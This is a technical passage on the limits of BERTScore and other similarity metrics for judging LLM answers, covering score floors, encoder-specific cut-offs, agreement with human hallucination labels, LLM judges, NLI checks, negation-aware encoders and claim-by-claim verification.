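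A simple model shows the effect. Suppose every token's vector has length 1 and combines a direction $u$ that all tokens share with a part $z_i$ of its own:

$$x_i=\sqrt{c}\,u+\sqrt{1-c}\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ also has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. If the individual parts of two unrelated tokens are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity of the tokens is exactly $c$. With $c = 0.75$, unrelated tokens still have a similarity of 0.75.

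Greedy matching raises the score further because it scores each token only by its most similar partner. Suppose, for illustration, that similarities between unrelated tokens are normally distributed with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 20 partners then has an average similarity of about 0.825, and the best of 100 about 0.85. Unrelated long texts therefore score higher than unrelated short ones, even with the same encoder.

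Common words also raise the scores of unrelated sentences. Most English sentences contain a full stop and words such as "the" or "of", which have a close match in almost any other sentence. Zhang and colleagues report a BLEU score of around zero for their random pairs, but BLEU counts runs of several words, so sentences with that score can still share single words.

According to the official software's release notes, as reposted by PyUp, the range of scores is "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa models, so good and bad examples get very similar scores.

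### Reading 0.83 to 0.85 as agreement

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. BERTScore F1, computed with the large RoBERTa model, was between 0.833 and 0.848. The paper describes this as high semantic alignment and concludes that the models preserve the meaning of the replies while using different words.

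Rescaling gives a very different impression. The fourth column below assumes the software's default settings, for which the baseline is 0.831.

| Model | BLEU-1 | Raw BERTScore F1 | Rescaled F1 | Cosine similarity of whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6% | 0.833 | 0.01 | 0.992 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.7% | 0.833 | 0.01 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 0.840 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 0.848 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

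Gemma's answers scored hardly higher against the summaries than two random sentences score against each other. The answers presumably had more in common with the summaries than random sentences would, since they responded to the questions, but the raw scores are not evidence of close agreement. In the RECOM comparison of five models, which used the replies themselves as references, the floor for random pairs was 0.843.

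The paper's other main evidence is the cosine similarity of whole texts, which exceeds 0.99 for all four models. To compute it, Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the RoBERTa vectors of all the tokens in each text. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each token and keeps what all tokens share. In the model above, two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens each would have a similarity of

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/n}.$$

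With $c = 0.75$ and 40 tokens, this is 0.992. Unrelated texts could therefore have a similarity above 0.99.

An NLI classifier gave less favourable results. It labelled 86% to 90% of the answers as neutral towards the summary, and only 9.0% of Gemma's answers and 3.4% of GPT-OSS's as following from it. Krishnappa and colleagues take this as a sign of free paraphrasing, but a summary should entail an answer that paraphrases it. The neutral label better fits answers that express a different view or add something new.

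A system that ignored its input and always returned the same fluent paragraph would also score near the floor. That score can look like success in fields where the right answer is hard to recover. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study systems that reconstruct language from brain recordings, and they list embedding-based metrics among the things that can make input with no brain signal appear informative. Their experiment with random noise measured retrieval accuracy, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for BERTScore.

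### A cut-off belongs to one encoder

The floor also depends heavily on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues published raw and rescaled scores for several translation models, and the baseline $b$ follows from the two:

$$b=\frac{F-\hat F}{1-\hat F}$$

In the table, the last column shows what a raw score of 0.85 becomes after rescaling with each baseline.

| Scored text | Encoder | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 | Baseline | Raw 0.85, rescaled |
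|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Multilingual BERT | 0.8674 | 0.6558 | 0.615 | 0.61 |
| English to French | Multilingual BERT | 0.8899 | 0.7061 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| German to English | Large RoBERTa | 0.9433 | 0.6642 | 0.831 | 0.11 |
| Example files in the software | Large RoBERTa | 0.9593 | 0.7590 | 0.831 | 0.11 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the download page of the official software. For German to English, the original paper names a smaller BERT model as the encoder in the text but the large RoBERTa model in a footnote. The footnote is almost certainly right, because the two RoBERTa rows give the same baseline.

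A raw score of 0.85 is well above the floor with multilingual BERT but barely above it with RoBERTa. A cut-off of 0.85 that works well with multilingual BERT would have to rise to about 0.93 with RoBERTa to stay at the same point between the floor and 1.

Raw and rescaled scores can rank models differently when the encoders differ. The German-to-English model has a higher raw score than the English-to-French one (0.943 versus 0.890) but a lower rescaled score (0.66 versus 0.71). Neither comparison proves which translations are better. Rescaling aligns the encoders' baseline scores, but a paraphrase or a wrong word may still lower the score more with one encoder than with another. A rescaled cut-off therefore also needs to be rechecked for each encoder.

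Language matters less than the encoder in this small sample. The German and French baselines differ by only 0.01 with the same encoder, though a language with a different script or less training text could differ more. The RoBERTa rows differ from the others in both encoder and language, so the table can't fully separate the two effects.

The choice of layer that supplies the vectors can also shift the scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend the 9th of 12 layers for the base version of BERT, the 7th of 24 for the large version of XLNet, and the 19th of 24 for a RoBERTa model with extra training in NLI. The official software prints a code with each result that records the encoder, the layer, whether rare words count for more, and the software versions. A published cut-off is hard to reuse without that information.

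A new task can also require a new cut-off, even if the settings stay the same. The standard baselines come from random sentences on the web, but answers to the same exam question share a topic and often much of their wording, so they will score higher than random sentences do, whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Rescaling keeps the order of answers

Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't help BERTScore tell true answers from false ones. For two answers scored with the same encoder and language,

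$$\hat F_1-\hat F_2=\frac{F_1-F_2}{1-b}.$$

The baseline is below 1, so the difference keeps its sign. With RoBERTa, every gap becomes about 5.9 times as large.

Suppose a sentence that copies most of the reference but reverses its meaning scores 0.985, and a correct paraphrase scores 0.930 (illustrative values). Rescaling changes these scores to 0.91 and 0.59, which makes the gap much easier to see, but the false sentence still scores higher. With or without rescaling, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the false sentence.

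### Tests against human labels

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested how well BERTScore matches human judgments with the best possible cut-off. They drew 300 questions roughly equally from three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

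One person labelled all the answers. An answer could add true details, but it counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, such as a wrong date. If the reference is "Paris", for example, "Paris, the capital of France" is correct, but "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination. The annotator could look things up when the reference was too short to settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.808).

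Valjakka and colleagues tried every BERTScore cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, separately for each model's answers. They reported results for two ways of choosing the cut-off. The first picked the one that worked best on all 300 answers, which overstates the metric's performance because the same answers were used for tuning and testing. The second was cross-validation, which set the cut-off on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been tested.

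They did the same for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The NLI method used an 11-billion-parameter model to estimate whether the reference entailed the answer. The table shows kappa between each method and the first annotator.

| Method | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, best cut-off | 0.387 | 0.486 | 0.415 |
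| BERTScore, cross-validated | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| ROUGE-L, best cut-off | 0.403 | 0.483 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE-L, cross-validated | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| NLI, cut-off of 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| NLI, best cut-off | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.395 |

The best cut-offs for BERTScore were 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84. Even with these cut-offs, its labels differed from the annotator's on 26% to 30% of the answers, and it did no better overall than counting shared words. For Llama, BERTScore accepted 52 of the 134 hallucinated answers. For Gemma, most of its errors were rejections of correct answers (56 of 186).

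NLI with the usual cut-off of 0.5 did far worse because it rejected 93% to 94% of the correct answers. The reference "Paris" doesn't entail that Paris is the capital of France, so this method treats a true addition like a false one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 helped, but the result was still no better than BERTScore's. Valjakka and colleagues tested only one NLI model and don't claim that it represents NLI systems in general.

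#### How stable the cut-off was

The cut-offs for BERTScore hardly changed in cross-validation. They stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 for Llama, at 0.85 for Gemma and between 0.84 and 0.85 for Mistral. They were also nearly the same across the three models, although Mistral tended to give longer answers. Kappa was at most 0.07 lower than with the best cut-off.

This suggests that poor calibration is not the main cause of the poor agreement. A user with a few hundred labelled answers could have found a nearly ideal cut-off, but BERTScore would still have disagreed with the annotator on more than a quarter of the answers. The scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so no single cut-off can separate them.

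A small change in the cut-off can affect many labels. For Llama, cross-validation produced 12 more false alarms and one fewer missed hallucination than the best overall cut-off. The reported cut-offs suggest that one of the three groups, about 100 answers, was labelled using 0.86 instead of 0.85. If so, 13 of those answers scored between 0.85 and 0.86. Rounding a cut-off to one decimal place could therefore mislabel many answers.

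The stability also applies only to one BERTScore set-up and one kind of task, short-reference questions in English answered by three small models. It doesn't show that a cut-off of 0.85 would work with another encoder, another layer, German text or page-long summaries. Given the baselines above, the same raw cut-off is very unlikely to work with both multilingual BERT and RoBERTa.

Agreement was also lower on the 258 answers that broke off because the model had reached its length limit. BERTScore's cross-validated kappa was 0.24 on these and 0.45 on complete answers. The second annotator's agreement with the first fell much less, from 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on truncated ones.

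#### LLM judges with two definitions of an error

Valjakka and colleagues also had seven LLM judges label the answers, using two main prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference doesn't support and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt instructed the judge to accept true additions and reject only contradictions and specific false details, as the human annotators did. Each cell shows kappa for Llama's, Gemma's and Mistral's answers, in that order.

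| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54, 0.59, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.69, 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.61, 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |

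With the correctness prompt, the four OpenAI and Anthropic judges agreed with the annotator far better than BERTScore. But GPT-5.4 did worse than BERTScore for all three models with the faithfulness prompt. It caught all of Mistral's hallucinated answers but also rejected 144 of its 147 correct ones. Llama-3-8B did worse than BERTScore with both prompts, so replacing BERTScore with an LLM judge doesn't guarantee better labels.

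The correctness prompt is also longer and includes a decision tree, which could have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers wrote a short version of it and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (structured) for the correctness prompts, and 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (structured) for the faithfulness prompts. Most of the difference therefore came from how the prompts define an error. In a separate test, a judge with the faithfulness prompt rejected 52.9% of correct answers, but only 23.2% after the researchers removed the additions from the answers.

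The comparison with BERTScore isn't entirely fair, because a judge with the correctness prompt can use facts that aren't in the reference. BERTScore has only the reference, which is often too short to show whether an added detail is true. BERTScore also doesn't apply the faithfulness rule. It penalizes added text, and no cut-off can make that penalty depend on whether the addition is allowed.

All these figures treat the first annotator's labels as correct. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.808, so some of those labels are probably wrong, and even a perfect method would occasionally disagree with them.

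### Ranking answers without a cut-off

AUROC can test a score without a cut-off, because it depends only on how the score ranks the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports the AUROC of several metrics on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered the questions, either without examples or with five sample questions and answers that showed the expected brief format. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

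| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

BERTScore ranked answers much better than chance, but worse than ROUGE. One likely reason is that the references were often just a name, a date or a number. A correct answer usually contains those exact words, which raises its ROUGE score, while BERTScore also gives partial credit for a different name or number. The examples may have improved BERTScore's ranking by making the answers shorter and closer to the references in form.

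GPT-4o-mini, another language model, produced the labels, so these results measure agreement with it rather than with people. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them much better than ROUGE did. But the researchers had deliberately chosen answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so the check doesn't show how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

#### Longer answers were more often wrong

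Janiak and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones and varied more in length. They suggest that a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one early error leads to others. When the models answered without examples, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.64 for both. BERTScore's 0.77 and 0.73 are higher, but part of BERTScore's advantage over chance may come from the length penalty. They didn't separate this effect from BERTScore's response to the content.

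In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. Measured performance rose with each repetition, from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset after four repetitions. This experiment concerned ROUGE, and the same result is unlikely with BERTScore because greedy matching lets every copy of a token match the same reference token. If the vectors stay the same, repeating the whole answer leaves precision, recall and F1 unchanged.

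#### What choosing a cut-off can achieve

When accurate and inaccurate texts have overlapping scores, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) recommend first deciding how many errors of each kind the application can tolerate, then setting the cut-off on labelled examples and checking it on others. They developed the procedure for a different metric, but it also applies to BERTScore.

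An AUROC of 0.77 makes it hard to choose a cut-off that catches most wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that rejects only 5% of the right answers catches about 27% of the wrong ones, and raising it to catch 95% of the wrong answers means rejecting about 73% of the right ones. Real scores won't follow these distributions exactly, but tuning the cut-off more carefully can't remove a trade-off of this size.

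Similarly, when Mistral answered without examples, BERTScore caught 99% of the wrong answers at the cut-off that Janiak and colleagues used, but only 59% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Rejecting every answer would have been almost as precise, since about 57% of all Mistral's answers were wrong according to the judge.

### Wrong labels in tests of hallucination detectors

Errors in these labels also affect research on hallucination detectors, which try to recognise a false answer without seeing the reference. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false. They often label an answer false if its score on a similarity metric falls below a cut-off, and then measure how well the detector predicts those labels.

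If the wrong labels have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they make it look worse than it is. Let $A$ be the detector's true AUROC, $p$ the share of real hallucinations among the answers labelled false, and $q$ their share among those labelled correct. The measured AUROC is then

$$A_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(p-q)(A-0.5).$$

In the Helsinki study, BERTScore at its best cut-off labelled 120 of Llama's answers as false, of which 82 were hallucinations. Another 52 hallucinations were among the 180 answers it labelled correct. This gives $p = 82/120 = 0.68$ and $q = 52/180 = 0.29$. Measured against these labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.62, and a perfect one would score 0.70.

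Wrong labels can also make a detector look better if it makes the same mistakes as the metric that produced them. For example, a metric may reject correct answers because they are long, and a detector may flag long answers too. The detector then scores higher for matching the metric's errors.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters by testing detectors against labels from both ROUGE and the LLM judge. For the ROUGE labels, they counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.3, a common cut-off. The table shows AUROC for five detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a dataset of real Google queries.

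| Detector | What it uses | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Spread of the model's internal vectors | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Differences between internal vectors for several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

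With ROUGE labels, measuring the answer's length beats every other method in the table. Semantic entropy comes last with those labels but first with the judge's. ROUGE labelled only 7.8% of these answers correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge, and scored every answer of more than 100 tokens below the cut-off. A detector that responds to length could therefore predict ROUGE's labels very well without recognising false claims.

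The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in performance for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage is the difference divided by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Scores don't always drop, either. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 with ROUGE labels to 0.832 with the judge's, so the ROUGE labels had made it look worse.

These comparisons used labels based on ROUGE. Labels based on BERTScore F1 could also favour length-sensitive detectors, but the size of the effect may differ because the two metrics penalise added text differently.

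Published detector tests also use very different cut-offs. Valjakka and colleagues list studies that accept an answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 or 0.5, and others that require a cosine similarity of 0.5 or 0.9 between text embeddings. On their 900 answers, the best ROUGE-L cut-offs were only 0.03 to 0.07. Higher cut-offs may make sense in other studies if their answers are shorter, but a cut-off taken from an earlier paper could reject most correct answers in a new dataset.

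*BEACON* labels an answer correct if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of any reference answer. By this rule, 61.2% of its 7,617 examples are hallucinations. *BEACON* acknowledges that semantic similarity can miss subtle factual errors. Its detector also uses similarities between sentence embeddings, so it may share some of the labels' errors. *BEACON* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for a proxy of SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore, but this figure depends on the same labels, so it could be too low or too high.

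## What repairs and replacements achieve

A better cut-off can't separate right and wrong answers whose scores overlap. Some researchers have therefore tried changing the encoder, the weights or the pieces of text that the score compares. Others have replaced similarity with a direct check of whether the reference supports or contradicts the answer.

### Encoders trained on inference

The simplest repair keeps BERTScore's formula but uses an encoder further trained on natural language inference (NLI). These models recognise contradictions well when used as classifiers. According to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), RoBERTa reaches 90.2% accuracy on MNLI, a standard NLI test, and the large DeBERTa model 91.1%.

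BERTScore makes little use of an NLI model's ability to detect contradictions, because it runs the encoder on each text separately and compares the vectors afterwards. An NLI classifier reads both texts together, so a "not" in one can affect how it processes the verb in the other. NLI training also rewards predicting the right label, which a model can do even if its vectors for "rose" and "fell" have a high cosine similarity.

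There is little evidence on how much such an encoder helps with negation. Koch and colleagues used one and found a larger drop than LexFlip did, but they also used different texts and edits. Training on more text from the relevant field isn't enough either, since FinBERT handled numbers no better than BERT.

### Training on negated sentences

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained two models to separate negated sentences from paraphrases. They started with about 17,000 pairs of contradictory sentences, most of them from a collection of Wikipedia claims and their refutations. They discarded pairs that differed too much in vocabulary or length.

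They also wrote a program that negates sentences by rule. It finds the main verb and adds or removes a negation, so "I enjoyed it so much" becomes "I did not enjoy it so much". They used it on 2,110 sentences from online reviews. They then used another model to paraphrase each original sentence, and included every pair a second time with its sentences swapped. The resulting dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 pairs, half negated and half equivalent.

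Anschütz and colleagues trained the models with a target score of 0 for negated pairs and 1 for paraphrases. They added 9,264 translations with human ratings so that the models would still respond to other errors.

One of the two models, NegBLEURT, is a version of BLEURT. Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT predicts a quality score directly after BERT processes the reference and candidate. The other, NegMPNet, is a version of the sentence encoder MPNet, and its score is the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors.

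On the test set, NegBLEURT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the targets, and NegMPNet's had 0.72. If half the targets were 0 and half were 1, these correlations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.88 and 0.92. The test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, so results on other text could be worse.

Anschütz and colleagues also used DEMETR, a set of translations with one deliberate error each. The figures show how sharply each metric's score falls.

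| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite word | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

BERTScore had the best results on negation and opposites in the original DEMETR study, but they were only 0.21 and 0.15.

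NegBLEURT's scores fall more steeply in general, as the last row shows, so dividing each drop by the drop in that row gives a fairer comparison. A negation lowers NegBLEURT's score 57% as much as an unrelated translation does, compared with 19% for BLEURT-20. For opposites, the share rises from 11% with BLEURT-20 to 23% with NegBLEURT. There is no gain for wrong numbers or wrong names, whose shares are about 6% and 24% respectively with both metrics.

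NegBLEURT responds much less to shuffled words than BLEURT-20, but its training may not be the cause, because it started from a very small version of BLEURT rather than from BLEURT-20. In a separate test, it matched that starting model on swapped, missing and repeated words.

NegMPNet allows a cleaner comparison because the table includes the model it started from. Its response to wrong names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Its average score on document search also fell, from 43.1 to 36.1, and its score on finding evidence for scientific claims fell from 65.6 to 30.8. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't harm the model's general quality, because gains in classification offset much of the loss. Those gains do little to help a fact-checking system that must find evidence first.

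#### Later versions

Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet, the encoder whose tests are described above, with more varied negations. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each of 31,000 sentences with four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedging, such as adding "probably". Training moved the embeddings of the negated versions away from the original sentence's and brought those of the hedged versions closer to it.

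In the global warming example, the new encoder, HedgeMPNet, lowers the similarity of the "hoax" sentence to 0.39 and raises that of the "no doubt" sentence to 0.85. On NevIR, the search test with contrasting queries, it got both queries right 40.6% of the time, compared with 18.1% for NegMPNet and 8.1% for the original. But a small general-purpose language model, Llama-3-8B, reached 74.0% on the same test without special training.

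Truong and colleagues also found that NegMPNet scored 46.8% on queries that exclude something, compared with 69.3% for the original model and 73.1% for HedgeMPNet. Training on one kind of negation can therefore hurt performance on another. On ordinary document search, HedgeMPNet's score fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Its treatment of hedges is also a drawback for checking facts, because "the drug may reduce mortality" and "the drug reduces mortality" are different claims.

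The kind of negation in the training data also matters in newer work. Tan and Blanco got better results from negations formed with affixes, such as "un-" and "-less".

None of this automatically carries over to BERTScore. Training for NegMPNet and HedgeMPNet optimizes a single vector for each sentence, which doesn't necessarily separate the token vectors that BERTScore matches.

### Changing the weights

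An embedding may contain information about negation that cosine similarity barely uses. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tried to bring it out without retraining the encoder. For each dimension $k$ of the vector, he measured how much it helps to place a paraphrase closer than a negated copy. The average contribution $\bar v_k$ then sets the dimension's weight:

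$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

A larger $a$ gives more weight to the dimensions that help. In the main test, encoders chose between a close paraphrase of a sentence and a simple negation of it. Eight recent encoders averaged 77.3% accuracy with the original vectors and 81.9% with the weighted ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.857.

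These weights helped less with harder sentences that combine negations and opposites, raising accuracy from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights learned from 200 of these harder examples raised accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%. The method therefore needs examples of the reversals it is supposed to detect. Cao tested whole-text vectors, so the size of any gain for BERTScore is unknown.

#### A penalty for reversed sentiment

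SAM, the sentiment penalty described earlier, leaves the vectors alone and lowers the finished score when the words that differ have opposite sentiment.

SAM can also detect a missing "not", because its dictionary gives that word the lowest possible value, −1. For one tweet, the correct translation says that God would not forgive someone, but the machine translation says that God would. SAM cuts the BERTScore from 0.96 to 0.48.

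The same rule can penalize a correct paraphrase, such as "the patient is not ill" for the reference "the patient is well". Suppose "well" has a value of 0.6 and "ill" has a value of −0.6. The reference's unmatched word, "well", is then positive, while the candidate's unmatched words, "not" and "ill", are both negative, with a weighted average of −0.85. The penalty is (0.6 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.725, which would lower a BERTScore of 0.95 to 0.26.

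Saadany and colleagues couldn't have found many such cases in their test, because their references stayed close to the machine's wording, but they did find other failures. SAM treats most prepositions as neutral, so it missed that changing "the benefit of me in this world" to "the benefit for me in this world" removes the sadness. It also missed a mistranslated insult because the wrong word was about as negative as the right one.

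### Comparing whole sentences with the source

Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, argue that similarity metrics had failed because researchers compared the wrong texts in the wrong units. Their metric, SBERTScore, compares each sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source article. If $a_i$ is the vector of summary sentence $i$ and $b_j$ that of source sentence $j$, the score for a summary of $N$ sentences is

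$$P_{\text{sent}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(a_i,b_j).$$

This is BERTScore precision with sentences in place of tokens. Splitting the article into sentences also prevents long texts from exceeding the encoder's limit.

The metric was tested on summaries of English news from nine datasets, with human labels for factual consistency. Results are reported as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries accepted and the share of inconsistent summaries rejected. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

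| Metric | Compared with | Unit | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference summary | Token | 0.500 |
| SBERTScore | Reference summary | Sentence | 0.499 |
| BERTScore | Source article | Token | 0.759 |
| SBERTScore's encoder | Source article | Token | 0.767 |
| SBERTScore | Source article | Sentence | 0.779 |

The choice of comparison text made a very large difference. A reference summary leaves out most of the article, so it can't be used to confirm a correct detail that it omits. Comparing sentences instead of tokens mattered far less, raising the result by only 0.012 with the same encoder. On summaries from the XSum dataset, most of which are a single sentence, SBERTScore did worse than BERTScore (0.605 against 0.695).

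SBERTScore's advantage on CNN and Daily Mail articles also came from accepting more correct summaries, not from catching more errors. In a subset with detailed labels, it accepted 52% of the correct summaries, compared with 34% for BERTScore. But when a summary attached a wrong action to people or things from the article, SBERTScore caught only 44% of the errors, compared with 64% for BERTScore.

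#### Reversed sentences

In a small negation test, Ye and colleagues compared three sentences with "I like rainy days because they make me feel relaxed".

| Sentence | BERTScore | SBERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoy rainy days because they make me feel calm. | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| I don't like rainy days because they don't make me feel relaxed. | 0.984 | 0.720 |
| I enjoy listening to music at rainy days. | 0.915 | 0.701 |

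SBERTScore separates the paraphrase from the opposite much better here, but it still scores the opposite slightly above a sentence that is compatible with the original.

One example with two negations is weak evidence, and the results of larger tests are less favourable. In LexFlip, sentence vectors responded to reversals about as weakly as BERTScore did. Cao found that encoders placed a simple negation closer to the original than a close paraphrase in almost a quarter of cases. For pairs that people rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

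Sentence vectors respond to meaning, but differences in wording often hide this response. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) first compared reversed sentences with complete rewrites. The rewrites moved the vector more in all 180 cases, but they shared only 6% of their words with the original, compared with about 72% for the reversals. In comparisons matched for shared wording, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36.

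This shows that embeddings can represent negation to some extent. A similarity cut-off still isn't safe, because correct answers in practice don't have matched wording.

The choice of comparison text explains much of BERTScore's failure on summaries, but not its failure on reversals. Many question-answering tests also lack a longer source text to compare against and have only the short reference.

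### How an NLI check works

An NLI check compares two statements, so the system first combines a bare answer such as "1932" with the question to form a statement. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) took this approach with DeBERTa models, which compared the resulting statement with a passage of evidence.

If the reference is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", a perfect NLI model would label four possible answers as follows.

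| Answer | Label | Accept only if entailed | Reject only if contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932. | Entailed | Accept | Accept |
| It opened in 1932 and is made of steel. | Neutral | Reject | Accept |
| It opened in 1932 and is made of concrete. | Neutral | Reject | Accept |
| It opened in 1942. | Contradicted | Reject | Reject |

If an answer correctly says that a bridge is made of steel but the reference doesn't mention the material, strict entailment rejects the answer, as it often did with correct answers in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues. The looser rule accepts it, but also accepts a false answer that names a different material. A better model can't solve this problem, because the information is missing from the reference.

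Contradictions are also harder to recognise than overall accuracy figures suggest. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models trained on MNLI consistently did worse on contradictions than on the other labels, possibly because people also disagree more about them. The models had particular trouble when the two texts might not refer to the same thing. For example, "revenue rose 2%" and "revenue fell 3%" contradict each other only if they concern the same company and period.

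### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checking splits a long answer into statements and compares each with the evidence, so it can show which part is wrong, unlike a single label for the whole answer. Suppose the reference says "The trial enrolled 400 patients and the drug did not reduce mortality," and the answer says "The trial enrolled 400 patients and the drug reduced mortality." A correct check would find that the enrollment claim matches the reference and the mortality claim contradicts it.

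| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the reference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 400 patients. | "The trial enrolled 400 patients" | Supported |
| The drug reduced mortality. | "the drug did not reduce mortality" | Contradicted |

One of the two claims is supported, so the score is 50%. For BERTScore, suppose that "did" and "not" each have a match at 0.75, "reduce" matches "reduced" at 0.92, and everything else matches perfectly. F1 is then 0.97. Adding more correct details from the reference would raise F1 further, but the second claim would still be labeled "contradicted".

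The share of supported claims can also hide a serious error, because both claims here count equally. *DeepFact* (2026) is stricter and labels a whole sentence contradicted if any part of it is contradicted. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instead labels each claim by its importance to the question. It also sets the date on which the claim must be true, because a correct figure can go out of date.

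Splitting an answer into claims creates new errors. A claim such as "It fell by 3%" cannot be checked without the sentence that identifies "it". *DeepFact* checks whole sentences to limit this problem.

The number of claims can also distort a comparison between two lists. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, had models extract claims from 60 online comments and paired them with claims from a human's list, scoring any surplus claim 0. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average BERTScore rose from 52.8 to 83.4 out of 100 after the researchers told it how many claims to extract.

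With the number given, people and an LLM judge both preferred Sonnet's claims most often. BERTScore ranked first a model that came third in the human vote. The top scores were close, however, so Makaiová and colleagues provide only weak evidence that the judge was better than BERTScore.

### Instructions for an LLM judge

An LLM judge can use the same three labels as an NLI model, but its prompt has to define them. If the prompt offers only "correct" and "incorrect", the judge may treat a detail that is absent from the reference like one that contradicts it. In the bridge example, the judge should label 1942 as contradicted and both materials as absent. The evaluator can then decide whether to reject absent details, ignore them or check them against another source.

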